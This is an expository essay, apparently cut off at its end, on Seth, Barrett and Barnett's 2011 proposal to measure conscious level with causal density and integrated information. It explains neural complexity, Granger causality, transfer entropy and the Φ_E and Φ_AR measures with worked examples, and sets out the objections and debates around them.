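# Seth, Barrett and Barnett on causal density and integrated information as measures of conscious level

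## The argument for measuring conscious level by differentiation and integration

In *Causal density and integrated information as measures of conscious level* (2011), published in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*, Anil Seth, Adam Barrett and Lionel Barnett of the University of Sussex looked for a number that could be computed from brain activity and would be high in alert wakefulness and low in dreamless sleep, coma and general anaesthesia. They reviewed recent work on two candidates, causal density and integrated information, and the theory behind them. They also presented new simulations showing where the two measures agree and differ, and discussed the obstacles to using them on real recordings.

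Causal density is, roughly, how much the elements of a system help to predict one another. Integrated information (Φ) is the information a whole system carries about its own past or future beyond what its parts carry separately. Both are meant to measure dynamical complexity, the coexistence of differentiation and integration. A system is differentiated when its parts behave differently, so that the whole can be in many distinct states. It is integrated when its parts influence or carry information about one another enough for the system to behave as a whole.

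### Conscious level

Conscious level is how conscious a creature is overall. Seth (2009), in *Explanatory Correlates of Consciousness*, defined it as "a position on a scale from brain-death to alert wakefulness". Conscious content is what makes up a particular scene, such as a patch of red, an itch or a regret. Looking from a red wall to a blue one changes content, while sinking into dreamless sleep changes level. Seth made the important assumption that the range of possible contents grows as the level rises.

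Behaviour is a poor guide to conscious level, since people can lie unresponsive under ketamine and report vivid experiences afterwards. Sarasso, Casali and colleagues pointed out in *Consciousness and complexity* (2021) that simple physiological markers have exceptions too. The brain's metabolic rate falls in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, but it rises in generalised seizures, when people also lose consciousness. Large, slow delta waves usually accompany unconsciousness, but conscious volunteers can show them after a dose of atropine. These problems make a measure with some theoretical basis appealing.

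### Some statistical terms

All these measures can take a set of time series as input. A time series is a list of values recorded at successive moments, such as the temperature of a room every hour. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages on the scalp and yields one time series per electrode.

Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about a variable. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

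H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A fair coin toss has an entropy of log 2, or 0.693 nats. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.325 nats, because its outcome is easier to predict. A continuous variable, such as a voltage, strictly has infinite entropy. But information is a difference between entropies, and Barrett and Seth (2011) explained in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data* that such differences stay well defined.

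Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a neighbour carries an umbrella on nine rainy days in ten and on one dry day in ten. For someone who cannot see the neighbour, the uncertainty about rain is 0.693 nats. A glance at the neighbour brings it down to 0.325. So the umbrella carries 0.368 nats about the rain, and the rain carries exactly as much about the umbrella. Mutual information is symmetric, and by itself it gives no clue that rain brings out umbrellas and not the reverse.

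A system is stationary when the probabilities of its states stay fixed over time, even though its state keeps changing. On a quiet weekday afternoon, the number of cars passing a house each minute varies around a steady average. During the morning rush the average rises, so the series is not stationary. Barrett and Seth noted that researchers can often bring neural data close to stationarity by removing trends or by cutting the recording into short windows. Their measures give a single value for each stationary stretch, so treating that value as conscious level assumes that the level stays constant throughout the stretch.

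The last tool is the linear autoregressive model with Gaussian noise, which predicts each variable as a weighted sum of past values plus a random disturbance that follows a bell curve. Take two adjoining rooms, and let x and y be the departures of their temperatures from average. One might have

xₜ = 0.7 xₜ₋₁ + 0.2 yₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

with a matching equation for y. Here ε is the noise, and the 0.2 is the pull of the second room on the first. With many variables the weights form a matrix A, and the model becomes Xₜ = A Xₜ₋₁ + εₜ. Its attraction is convenience. In a Gaussian system every mutual information follows from the variances and covariances alone; for two variables with correlation ρ it is −½ log(1 − ρ²), so a correlation of 0.5 amounts to 0.144 nats. Real brains do not always oblige. Barrett and Seth observed that the spiking of populations of neurons typically follows an exponential distribution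 instead of a bell curve.

### From the dynamic core to the 2011 argument

The idea of combining differentiation and integration goes back to the dynamic core hypothesis, which the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman published in 1998. They started from the observation that every experience is both integrated, because a person has it as a whole, and differentiated, because it is one of a vast number of possible experiences. In a summary in the Swartz Foundation's *Toward Animal Models of Attention and Consciousness*, Tononi cited our ability to enter any of countless conscious states within a fraction of a second as evidence of differentiation. The hypothesis was that consciousness comes from interactions among groups of neurons that are both specialised and integrated, rather than from brain cells as such. A mathematical measure of dynamical complexity should then be able to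 identify this kind of activity.

Seth and colleagues inherited this reasoning. With its steps written out, it goes as follows.

1. Each conscious scene differs from countless others, and yet the person experiences it as one.
2. The brain activity that accounts for these two features should itself be differentiated and integrated.
3. Causal density, integrated information and similar measures detect activity that is both at once.
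4. So these measures are good candidates for tracking conscious level.

Seth and colleagues state the second step only briefly in the paper's abstract, writing that conscious scenes "are distinguished by the same dynamical features" as the activity that the measures detect. These dynamics belong to neurons, so it is a substantive hypothesis that they mirror how a scene looks and feels to the person experiencing it. Barrett presented it as a hypothesis in a 2013 talk, *Information integration, Granger causality and measuring conscious level*. He proposed that, given the basic structure of experience, conscious level "must somehow correlate" with how far neural dynamics generate and integrate information at the same time, which leaves open how the two are connected.

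### Doubts about the description of experience

It is disputed whether anyone can identify such general features by examining experience. The sharpest doubts concern integrated information theory (IIT), Tononi's later theory, which identifies consciousness with integrated information and now starts from six "axioms" about every conceivable experience. In *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness* (2018), the philosopher Tim Bayne argued that a supposed axiom is either not really axiomatic or too thin to put a substantive constraint on a theory of consciousness.

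The second half of the dilemma applies to the unity of experience. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) explain the axiom of integration by saying that anyone who tries to conceive of an experience that is not unified ends up conceiving of two unified experiences. This explanation makes unity hard to deny by settling how to count experiences, but a neuroscientist can learn little from a counting rule about what to look for in the cortex.

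Seth described differentiation by saying that each conscious scene has many different parts and is therefore one of a vast repertoire. But IIT allows for experiences with only one component. If such experiences exist, having many parts is not a universal feature of experience, and differentiation supports only the weaker claim that each experience differs from others that might have occurred.

Barrett and colleagues do not contest the axioms. They find all of them obvious on introspection except "exclusion", which states that no experience coincides with others that have slightly more or less content. The 2011 argument needs weaker premises. Seth asked only for properties common to most or all conscious experiences, and a measure could track conscious level well even if some rare meditative state lacked one of them. The argument therefore does not need a self-evident starting point. It is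 more vulnerable to the objection that its starting point is too vague. The phrase "experienced as one" does not determine a single formula, which helps to explain why several have been proposed.

Even if experience is both differentiated and integrated, we need a reason to think that the neurons share these features, because an explanation need not resemble the thing it explains. Nothing in the brain turns red when someone sees red, for example. There is a decent argument for differentiation. If every difference in experience depends on some difference in the brain, then a person capable of countless distinct experiences must have a brain capable of at least as many distinct states. Integration is harder to argue for. A unified experience plausibly needs neurons that interact, but its unity does not entail that they do, so this part of the argument has to rely on evidence.

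Sarasso and colleagues searched PubMed and found 182 original studies that applied complexity-related measures to human brain signals in conditions such as sleep, anaesthesia, epilepsy and brain injury. Every study that compared the presence of consciousness with its absence found higher complexity when consciousness was present. This held in REM sleep, when people often dream, and under ketamine, so the measures were not merely tracking whether someone was awake and responsive. This unanimity calls for some caution, because a search for complexity terms mostly finds groups that already favoured complexity, and negative results are less likely to be published. The studies also used many different measures, so they make a good case for a general link between complexity and consciousness but a much weaker one for any particular formula.

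### Why synchrony and noise both fail

Integration alone does not seem to be enough to measure conscious level. Conscious perception plausibly requires distant regions to coordinate, but neurons also fire synchronously over wide areas in deep non-REM sleep and in seizures. Barrett and Seth gave the example of absence seizures, brief lapses of consciousness in which synchrony between the thalamus and the cortex increases. In ordinary wakefulness, by contrast, an EEG shows fast oscillations of low amplitude.

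Variety alone has the opposite problem. Entropy is highest when every element varies independently, like the dots of snow on an untuned television, and elements that are fully independent don't form a system.

A system of eight elements, each on half the time, illustrates the contrast between integration and differentiation. If all eight switch together, the system has only two states and an entropy of 0.693 nats, the same as a single coin toss. The state of any one element determines the states of the others, so integration is complete and differentiation is almost nil. If the eight switch independently, the system has 256 equally likely states and an entropy of 5.545 nats, but the mutual information between any two separate groups of elements is zero. A measure of dynamical complexity should give both systems low scores and give high scores only to systems in between. This requirement doesn't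 specify which intermediate systems should score highest, so measures that agree about the extremes can still disagree about the rest.

### Whether conscious states lie on one scale

A measure of conscious level also presupposes that there are levels. In *Are there levels of consciousness?* (2016), Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen challenged the assumption that global states of consciousness, such as non-REM sleep, wakeful rest or general anaesthesia, fall into a single order from less conscious to more. A person having a vivid dream may have richer imagery than someone who is awake but drowsy, while the drowsy person can answer a question. It is far from clear which of them is more conscious, and if there is no answer, no single number can rank the two correctly.

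The 2011 argument starts from features that every conscious scene has, but these features alone cannot explain why some conditions should count as more conscious than others. Seth's assumption that the range of possible contents grows with conscious level would fill this gap, but global states differ in other respects too.

By April 2026 all three authors of the 2011 paper had accepted the objection. Together with four colleagues they wrote that global states "can only be properly characterised in a multi-dimensional framework". For IIT they suggested that a suite of quantities might replace the single number Φ:

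- the average of Φ over a period, as a measure of the intensity of consciousness;
- the variation over time in IIT's "cause-effect structure" (its map of how a system's parts constrain one another's past and future states), as a measure of how much the contents change;
- the complexity of that structure, as a measure of how complex the experience is.

Their test case was a large grid of inactive logic gates. Φ increases without limit as such a grid gets larger, which critics of IIT had taken as a reason to reject the theory. On the three-part description, the grid has high average Φ, no variation and minimal complexity, so it is classed as minimally conscious whatever its size. Barrett and colleagues admitted that such a suite of measures would probably still miss other dimensions, such as the sense of self and the capacity for suffering.

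A single number could still separate the conditions that Seth and colleagues named, even if dreams and drowsiness have no fixed order, because alert wakefulness is far from coma, dreamless sleep and general anaesthesia. Sarasso and colleagues took this modest position, treating whether consciousness is present as a question that comes before any distinction of levels. The concession does remove support for the finer reading of the 2011 project, on which a higher value in one conscious person than in another means more consciousness.

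### Explanation or identity

Differentiation and integration have been used to argue for two quite different conclusions. Seth concluded that they could yield "explanatory correlates" of consciousness. An ordinary neural correlate is brain activity that accompanies an experience, while an explanatory correlate also accounts for some general property of experience, as integrated activity might account for the unity of a scene.

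Tononi drew a stronger conclusion from differentiation and integration. In *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), he argued that consciousness corresponds to a system's capacity to integrate information, and that Φ measures its quantity. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues stated the theory more explicitly in *System Integrated Information* (2023), where they wrote that an experience is identical to a cause-effect structure. An identity has to hold in every system, including logic gates, so one clear counterexample would refute it, whereas an explanatory correlate does not have to meet that standard. Barrett and Seth said in 2011 that one could use Φ to account for particular aspects of consciousness "without the further step of claiming identity". By 2022, Barrett, Seth and others were calling this position weak IIT and the identity claim strong IIT.

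The 2011 argument needs only the weaker position, that consciousness requires dynamical complexity. A bare correlation between the two would give no reason, ahead of the data, to prefer causal density to delta waves, and claiming that they are identical would go far beyond what a "good candidate" requires. If consciousness requires dynamical complexity, then very low complexity is evidence that a person is unconscious, but high complexity shows much less, since, as Barrett and colleagues note, the dynamic core hypothesis never specified what would be sufficient for consciousness. Trusting a high reading from an unresponsive patient therefore has to be justified by earlier tests on people whose condition was known, and a high reading from a simulated network is no evidence that the network feels anything.

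## Neural complexity and causal density

### Neural complexity

Four years before they published the dynamic core hypothesis, Tononi and Edelman had already helped to devise a measure that rewards differentiation and integration together. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1994), in *A measure for brain complexity*, called it neural complexity. Take a system X of n elements, pick a subset S of k elements, and find the mutual information between S and the rest of the system at the same moment. Average this over all subsets of size k, then add up the averages for every size up to half the system:

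C_N(X) = Σₖ ⟨I(S; X − S)⟩ₖ, for k = 1 to n/2,

where ⟨ ⟩ₖ is the average over subsets of size k. A split contributes a lot only if the subset can be in many states and those states make a difference to the rest. Tononi and colleagues described segregation as the relative independence of small subsets, and integration as a marked lack of independence in large ones. Neural complexity is meant to be highest when a system has both.

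In the system of eight on-off elements, every split contributes nothing if the elements switch independently, so the total is zero. If they all switch together, every split contributes 0.693 nats and the total is 2.77 nats. The total is higher, at 6.65 nats, if any three elements vary independently while any five determine the states of the other three.

For Gaussian variables the calculation needs only the covariance matrix Ω. The entropy of a group of Gaussian variables depends on the determinant of its covariance matrix, written |Ω|, which measures how large a volume the group's states spread over. The mutual information between S and the remainder R is then

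I(S; R) = ½ log( |Ω_S| |Ω_R| / |Ω| ).

Barnett, Buckley and Bullock (2010), in *A Graph Theoretic Interpretation of Neural Complexity*, found that when connections are weak, neural complexity depends mainly on how many there are, how strong they are and how many run in both directions. Triangles of connections have the next largest effect. The paper also reported an error in the covariances that Tononi and colleagues had calculated for their model networks, but the error does not affect the definition of neural complexity.

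Neural complexity can be large in highly integrated systems, although Barnett, Buckley and Bullock expected it to be small in them, as it is in highly segregated ones. With two Gaussian variables, neural complexity is just their mutual information, which grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. Near-perfect synchrony can therefore get the highest score, even though the measure ought to be low in a seizure. In *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain*, Zamora-López, Chen and colleagues (2016) used a different measure that avoids this problem. It depends on how widely the correlations between pairs of elements are spread, so it is zero both when all pairs are uncorrelated and when all are perfectly correlated.

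Averaging over splits can also hide that parts of a system are completely disconnected. Suppose the eight elements form four pairs with no connections between them, and the two members of each pair always match. Neural complexity is still 4.95 nats, well above the score for lockstep. Integrated information deals with such cases by using the weakest split.

Neural complexity ignores time, and this is the limitation that led most directly to causal density. Shuffling the moments of a recording into random order would not change the score. The measure also does not show whether A drives B or B drives A.

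### Granger causality

Granger causality takes account of time and direction. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018) recount in *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience* that the economist Clive Granger built on an idea of Norbert Wiener's. On this view, a cause comes before its effect and contains information about the effect that no other variable does.

To find the Granger causality from Y to X, given the other recorded variables Z, an analyst compares two regressions:

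1. Predict X from the past of X and the past of Z, and call the prediction error ε.
2. Add the past of Y to the predictors, and call the new error ε′.
3. Take the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances:

F(Y→X | Z) = log( var(ε) / var(ε′) ).

If Y's past does not improve the prediction, the two variances are equal and F is zero. F cannot be negative, because extra information never makes the best prediction worse.

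Suppose the model of two adjoining rooms has weights of 0.7 on a room's own last temperature and 0.2 on the other's, and the noise in each room is independent with a variance of 1. Predicting the first room's temperature from the past of both rooms gives an error variance of 1, while using only the first room's past gives 1.074 at best. The Granger causality from the second room to the first is therefore log 1.074, or 0.071 nats.

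The other variables Z control for common causes. If the door between the rooms is shut but a boiler warms one room a few minutes before the other, the temperature of the first room helps to predict that of the second, although no heat passes between them. If the analyst includes the boiler's record in both regressions, this apparent influence disappears, because the first room's temperature doesn't improve the prediction beyond what the boiler's record provides.

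### Causal density

Seth introduced causal density in 2005 as the fraction of all possible links that are statistically significant. A system of n elements has n(n − 1) possible links, since each element might help to predict each of the others. If 14 of the 56 possible links among eight elements are significant, causal density is 0.25. This version conveniently lies between 0 and 1, but it gives weak and strong links equal weight. A longer recording can also raise it by making weak links detectable.

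Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, defined causal density instead as the average strength of the links:

cd(X) = [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ F(Xᵢ→Xⱼ | all other elements),

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different elements. An average is sensitive to strength, though a few very strong links can dominate it.

A simple case shows how this rewards integration and differentiation at once. With two elements and regressions that look back only one step, the Granger causality from y to x is

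F = log( 1 + b² σ_y² (1 − ρ²) / σ_ε² ).

Here b is the weight of y in the equation for x, σ_y² is the variance of y, σ_ε² is the variance of the noise in x, and ρ is the correlation between x and y at the same moment. If b is zero, y has no influence on x, so F is zero. F is also zero if ρ is 1, because y is then a copy of x and its past adds no information to x's own. Elements must therefore differ to provide new information, and they must interact for that information to help predict what they do next. Causal density is zero when elements move in lockstep, as it should be, but neural complexity may not be.

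Because causal density penalizes copies, it can miss an influence that several elements carry redundantly. Suppose that A and an exact copy of A both drive B. Neither adds anything to the prediction of B once the other is included, so both links come out as zero, even though the pair may drive B strongly.

Granger causality between groups avoids this problem, because A and its copy can be placed in the same group. Barrett, Barnett and Seth adopted a formula that the econometrician John Geweke proposed in 1982, which replaces the error variance with the determinant of the errors' covariance matrix. The formula is useful for EEG, where each electrode picks up a mixture of sources, because linear mixing among the signals within a group does not change the result. Mixing across groups can still distort it.

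### Transfer entropy and the link to neural complexity

Causal density comes from regression and neural complexity from information theory, so it isn't obvious that they have much to do with each other. Transfer entropy connects them. Thomas Schreiber introduced it in 2000 as the amount by which Y's past reduces uncertainty about X, beyond what the past of X and Z already achieves:

T(Y→X | Z) = H(X | X⁻, Z⁻) − H(X | X⁻, Y⁻, Z⁻),

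where the superscript minus denotes the past of a variable. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that F = 2T whenever the variables are jointly Gaussian. The proof is short. The uncertainty that remains about a Gaussian variable after the best linear prediction is half the logarithm of the error variance, plus a constant. The constants cancel in the subtraction, leaving half the logarithm of the ratio of the error variances, which is half of F. In the two-room model the transfer entropy is 0.0355 nats. The reduction in Granger causality between correlated variables carries over as well, as *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) points out.

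This result justifies using simple linear regressions, at least for Gaussian data, because a stationary Gaussian process has no nonlinear dependence. When the data are not Gaussian, the two quantities may not be equivalent, and a transfer entropy estimated without the Gaussian assumption would be more general. However, Barnett and colleagues warned that crude estimates often fail to converge on the right answer, and said they knew of no general result for testing significance.

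Transfer entropy is the mutual information between the past of Y and the present of X, given the past of X and Z. Barrett, Barnett and Seth used group Granger causality to define a version of causal density that resembles neural complexity much more closely. They divided the system in two, took the Granger causality from one side to the other, and averaged over all possible splits, first for each number of elements on the predicting side and then across those numbers. For Gaussian systems, this "bipartition causal density" is an average of the mutual information between the past of one part and the present of the other. Neural complexity averages the same kind of quantity over the same splits, but with both parts in the present. Shuffling the time points of a long recording would therefore reduce bipartition causal density to nearly zero but leave neural complexity unchanged.

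Calculating causal density across every split of a system into two parts takes more computation than calculating it between pairs. Eight electrodes have 56 directed links and 127 splits, which is manageable, but 64 electrodes have 4,032 links and more than nine billion billion splits. The original pairwise measure is therefore much easier to use on a large recording, and unlike Φ, it doesn't require a search for the minimum information bipartition.

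### Prediction and mechanism

Granger causality measures prediction, though its name implies more. Barnett and colleagues said in 2009 that only disturbing a system and observing the effects can identify its physical causal structure unambiguously. *Granger Causality of the Electroencephalogram Reveals Abrupt Global Loss*, a study of propofol anaesthesia, suggests that "Granger precedence" might be a more accurate name.

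In 2017 Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon of Massachusetts General Hospital made a more specific version of this objection, showing that Granger causality does not depend on the internal dynamics of the receiving element. In the two-room model, changing the first room's dependence on its own last temperature from 0.7 to 0.3 would make that room behave quite differently, but the Granger causality from the second room would still be exactly 0.071. Neuroscientists often want to explain why a region oscillates at a certain frequency, and for this purpose ignoring the region's own dynamics is a serious omission.

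Barnett and colleagues replied that Granger causality has a different purpose from the one assumed in this criticism. Methods such as dynamic causal modelling test hypotheses about the circuit that produced the data, whereas Granger causality describes the flow of information among the recorded signals, much as a correlation describes their association. Stokes and Purdon responded to an earlier version of this argument in *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al* (2017). They accepted the distinction in principle but doubted that investigators would maintain it in practice, because those who need to interpret a result will tend to read information flow as mechanism.

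I think that is too pessimistic as an objection to causal density.

A measure of conscious level doesn't have to show how elements are physically connected. But the objection does limit what "integration" can mean here, because high causal density shows that elements carry predictive information about one another, which they can do without interacting.

### Hidden causes and slow sampling

Conditioning works only on recorded variables. If nobody measures the boiler, its effect looks like an influence of one room on the other. The same can happen when a deep brain structure drives several cortical areas at different delays and the electrodes pick up only the cortex. Barrett, Barnett and Seth discussed a partial remedy called partial Granger causality, which adds the present values of the other recorded variables to both regressions in the hope that they carry traces of the hidden cause. It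 helps only if the hidden cause affects all the recorded variables roughly equally, which is hard to check when the cause is unobserved.

Slow sampling creates a different problem. If one region affects another within ten milliseconds but a scanner takes an image every two seconds, cause and effect usually fall within the same image. Much of the influence then shows up as simultaneous correlation, which Granger causality does not count.

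Slow sampling, filtering and measurement noise also make the recorded signal depend on past noise. Ordinary autoregressive models need a great many past values to capture this dependence. Barnett and Seth (2015), in *Granger causality for state space models*, showed how to calculate Granger causality from a more flexible class of models that handles such signals with fewer parameters. In simulations, their estimates had less bias and more statistical power. *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (2016) noted that the sampling distribution of these estimates was still unclear, which complicates significance tests. Better models also cannot recover influences that begin and end between the samples of a slow recording.

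### The dispute over bias

Stokes and Purdon also argued that estimates of Granger causality can be severely biased or highly variable. These problems come from fitting the two regressions separately. In the two-room model, the full regression needs only one past value from each room. The regression on the first room alone needs a much longer history, because that room's distant past contains indirect information about the second room. An analyst who uses one past value in both regressions gets 0.082 nats instead of the true 0.071. Adding more past values reduces this bias, but each extra coefficient makes the estimate more variable.

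Barnett and colleagues answered that researchers had known about this problem for years and had already solved it by fitting only the full model and deriving the other error variance from it mathematically. They tried this on Stokes and Purdon's three-element example, with 10,000 simulated series of 500 observations each, and the exaggerated bias and variance disappeared. Faes, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2017), in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, likewise judged that the critique had targeted an outdated formulation, though one still in use. Stokes and Purdon conceded that a single fit avoids these problems but noted that many analysts still fitted two models. Their criticism on this point is valid for that common practice, but not for Granger causality itself.

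A smaller bias remains even with a single fit. Since an estimate cannot fall below zero, chance fluctuations push it above zero even when there is no link. For two unrelated series, with ten past values in the regression and 1,000 time points, the expected estimate is about 0.01 nats. Causal density averages many such estimates, and averaging does not remove this upward bias. Shorter recordings therefore tend to give higher causal density. A fair comparison between sleep and wakefulness needs recordings of equal length or a correction based on surrogate data, in which the analyst has destroyed any real links.

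## Integrated information and the difficulty of computing it

Causal density averages the predictive links throughout a system, while integrated information measures only the information that would be lost by dividing the system where its parts are most weakly connected.

### The 2008 measure

The versions of Φ that researchers compute from data descend from a measure that Balduzzi and Tononi (2008) set out in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*. They illustrated the idea with a digital camera whose sensor is made of a million on-off photodiodes. The sensor can be in 2^1,000,000 states, so each picture rules out a vast number of alternatives and carries a great deal of information. But the sensor integrates none of this information, because the photodiodes do not interact. Sawing the chip into a million pieces would not change how any photodiode responds to light.

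The calculation starts from the system's present state and works backwards:

1. Assume that every possible past state was equally likely.
2. Use the rules that govern the elements to find out which past states could have led to the present one, and with what probability.
3. Take the fall in entropy between these two steps. This is the information that the present state carries about the past.
4. Repeat the procedure for each part alone, treating the other parts as random noise.
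5. Measure how much more narrowly the whole pins down the past than the parts do together.

Suppose a system has three elements, each of which switches on only if both of the others were on a moment earlier. The system has eight possible past states. If only the third element is on now, the first two must have been on and the third off, so the uncertainty about the past state falls from log 8 to zero and the present state carries 2.08 nats of information. If all three are off now, four past states are possible, and the present state carries only 0.69 nats.

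Suppose a system has four elements in two separate pairs, and each element copies its partner. The present state of the whole system identifies its past state exactly, which gives 2.77 nats of information. Each pair also identifies its own past state, which gives 1.39 nats, so the whole gives no more information than the two pairs together and Φ is zero. Dividing the system so that both sets of partners are separated would give 2.77 nats of apparent integration. Balduzzi and Tononi therefore searched for the partition across which the system integrates the least information.

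Averaged over all present states, the measure has a simple form:

I(X₀; X₁) − Σₖ I(Mᵏ₀; Mᵏ₁),

where X₀ and X₁ are the past and present of the whole, and Mᵏ₀ and Mᵏ₁ are those of its k-th part.

### Continuous signals and memory

The first step of this procedure fails for most brain recordings because it requires spreading probability evenly over the system's possible states. This is impossible over an unlimited range, since every finite stretch would receive zero probability. The system therefore needs a finite set of states, or at least strict limits on its values, but the voltage across a neuron's membrane has no precise limits.

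The second step requires dynamics without memory, in which the future depends only on the present. A pendulum's position at the bottom of its swing does not show which way it is moving, so predicting the next position takes the last two, and a record of positions alone has memory. Imposing a starting position on such a system also requires supplying a history. Barrett and Seth listed three ways to do this: making all the earlier states random and independent, setting all but the latest to zero, or randomising a single past state and letting a model fill in the rest. They saw no obvious reason to prefer any of these, so the 2008 measure has no unique value for a system with memory.

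### Φ_E and Φ_AR

In January 2011 Barrett and Seth removed both restrictions with one change. They replaced the assumed past with the distribution of states that the system actually visits, and called the result Φ_E, for "empirical". For a split B of the system into two parts, M¹ and M², they defined

φ(B) = I(Xₜ₋₁; Xₜ) − I(M¹ₜ₋₁; M¹ₜ) − I(M²ₜ₋₁; M²ₜ).

This is the mutual information between the whole system's past and present states, minus the sum of the same quantity for each part. The past state can be more than one time step before the present.

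Φ_E is the value of φ(B) at the minimum information bipartition, but finding this split requires a correction. A single element can share only so much information with the rest of the system, so the smallest raw value usually comes from cutting off one element, and Φ would almost always be trivially small. Barrett and Seth followed Balduzzi and Tononi in dividing by the entropy of whichever part has less of it:

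K(B) = min{ H(M¹), H(M²) }.

Integrated information is calculated for the split B with the smallest φ(B)/K(B), where K(B) is a normalization factor. The reported value is φ(B) without dividing by K(B), so that it is still an amount of information.

For Gaussian data, each mutual information is ½ log(|Ω|/|Ω′|), where Ω is the covariance matrix of the present state and Ω′ is the covariance left over after the best linear prediction from the past. For other data, estimating the entropies can require more observations than a laboratory can collect. Barrett and Seth therefore proposed a second measure, Φ_AR ("auto-regressive"), which applies the Gaussian formula to any data. Φ_AR measures how much better the present state of the whole system predicts its past than the present states of the parts predict theirs. For Gaussian data, it equals Φ_E.

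When Barrett and Seth gave their model networks exponentially distributed noise, Φ_AR stayed close to its Gaussian values. This is weaker support than it seems, because the covariances in a linear system depend on the variance of the noise and not on its shape, and they kept the variance at 1. The test does not show how well Φ_AR works when the dynamics are nonlinear.

### Capacity and process

The 2008 measure is closer to measuring what a system can do than what it is doing, while Φ_E is closer to measuring its actual activity. Balduzzi and Tononi found that some networks had a positive Φ even when every element was silent, because silence still ruled out some past states. Φ_E could not measure any information in a recording of permanent silence, because the recording contains no variation.

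Barrett and Seth described this as a shift from capacity (what a system could do) to process (what it does), and connected it with William James's view of consciousness as a process. The contrast is not absolute, because the 2008 measure also varies with the system's current state, and a long enough recording of some systems will include everything they can do.

Proponents of IIT regard the shift as a loss. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2024) argue in the *Integrated Information Theory Wiki*, a guide from Tononi's centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, that separating causes from correlations requires setting a system's units to every possible state and observing what follows. They are right that passive recordings cannot separate the two, a weakness Φ_E shares with Granger causality. But they accept that nobody could carry out the full procedure on a brain.

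### Φ_E in networks of eight elements

Barrett and Seth calculated Φ_E for several eight-element networks with linear dynamics and independent Gaussian noise. They also adapted the 2008 measure to these continuous systems by assuming a past in which the elements kept their usual variances but were independent of one another.

| Network | Φ_E (nats) | Adapted 2008 measure (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0.032 | 0.032 |
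| One-way ring | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Two-way ring | 0.128 | 0.131 |
| Uniform network, every element linked to every other | 0.080 | 0.076 |
| Best network from evolutionary search, equal strengths | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Best network from evolutionary search, variable strengths | 0.297 | 0.265 |

The number of connections cut explains the first three values. In the one-way networks, a connection of strength 0.25 carries −½ log(1 − 0.25²), or 0.032 nats. Cutting the network in half breaks one connection in the chain, two in the one-way ring, and four in the two-way ring. In the uniform network, each element receives the same total input as in the two-way ring, but the input is spread thinly over seven sources and the elements have no distinct roles. A measure of dynamical complexity should give this network a low score, as this one does.

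A less expected result was that adding a few long-range shortcuts to the two-way ring, as in a "small-world" network, left Φ_E between 0.127 and 0.129. To find higher values, Barrett and Seth used a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered the connections in a population of 30 networks and favoured those with the highest Φ_E. After 200 generations the best networks had irregular wiring, which fits the idea that integrated information needs differentiation as well as integration.

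These high values were fragile. More than a fifth of single alterations to the network with the highest Φ_E cut that value by at least half. This is a difficulty for a measure of conscious level, because a brain's connections change constantly without large drops in conscious level. However, one connection matters far more in a network of eight elements than in one of billions.

### Nearly tied splits

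One of the rings with shortcuts, which Barrett and Seth labelled 1(g), exposed a more basic problem. Its minimum information bipartition has a corrected value of 0.0213 and a φ of 0.127. Another, less even split has a corrected value of 0.0218 and a φ of 0.097. The corrected values, which determine the choice of split, are almost equal, but the φ values are quite different.

A small estimation error can therefore change Φ_E by about a quarter. In ten simulated recordings of 3,000 time points each, six estimates fell near 0.127 and four near 0.097. With 10,000 points, only four fell near the correct value. The other ring and chain networks gave stable estimates, but an experimenter with a real recording would not know in advance whether the recording had a near tie.

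Unlimited data would resolve the question for 1(g), but better estimation cannot remove the abrupt change in Φ_E that occurs when the measure switches to a different split. Barrett and Seth found this jump when they gradually weakened one connection in the best equal-strength network. A near tie between splits in the same network explains why the adapted 2008 measure gives it half the value of Φ_E.

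IIT had presented Φ as a fundamental property, comparable to mass or charge. It is hard to see how such a property could depend on the choice of K(B), since no fact about the system requires dividing by the smaller entropy. Dropping the correction would bring back the trivially small values, but if the corrected value were reported, Φ would no longer be an amount of information. For continuous signals, the correction also depends on the units. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) note in *Measuring Integrated Information* that the entropy of a continuous variable changes when the variable is rescaled. Converting some channels of a recording from volts to microvolts could therefore change which split is selected, even though it would not change any mutual information.

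An explanatory correlate of consciousness does not have to be a fundamental quantity, so these results are a smaller problem for the 2011 project than for IIT. They still make it risky to compare Φ_E between two recordings, because a difference may reflect only a switch from one split of the system to another.

### Negative values and Φ_R

Φ_E can also be negative, which makes no sense for an amount of integration. For example, if two thermometers are in the same room, this hour's reading on either one helps predict the next hour's, and having both adds little. The pair therefore carries about as much information as one thermometer, but the formula subtracts the information in each, so it subtracts the shared part twice and gives a negative result.

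Mediano, Seth and Barrett suggested interpreting Φ_E as "net synergy". Synergy is information that the parts provide only in combination, and redundancy is information that each provides alone. Φ_E is positive when the whole predicts its future better than the parts do and negative when redundancy outweighs synergy, so a system with a negative Φ_E may still contain plenty of synergy.

Barrett and Seth had also considered an alternative that cannot be negative. The average 2008 measure can be written as either the information lost or the uncertainty gained when the system is split. The two are equal if all past states are equally likely, but with the observed distribution they differ by the mutual information between the parts at the same moment. The alternative uses the uncertainty gained, which includes simultaneous correlation and can exceed the total information that the system's past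 and present share.

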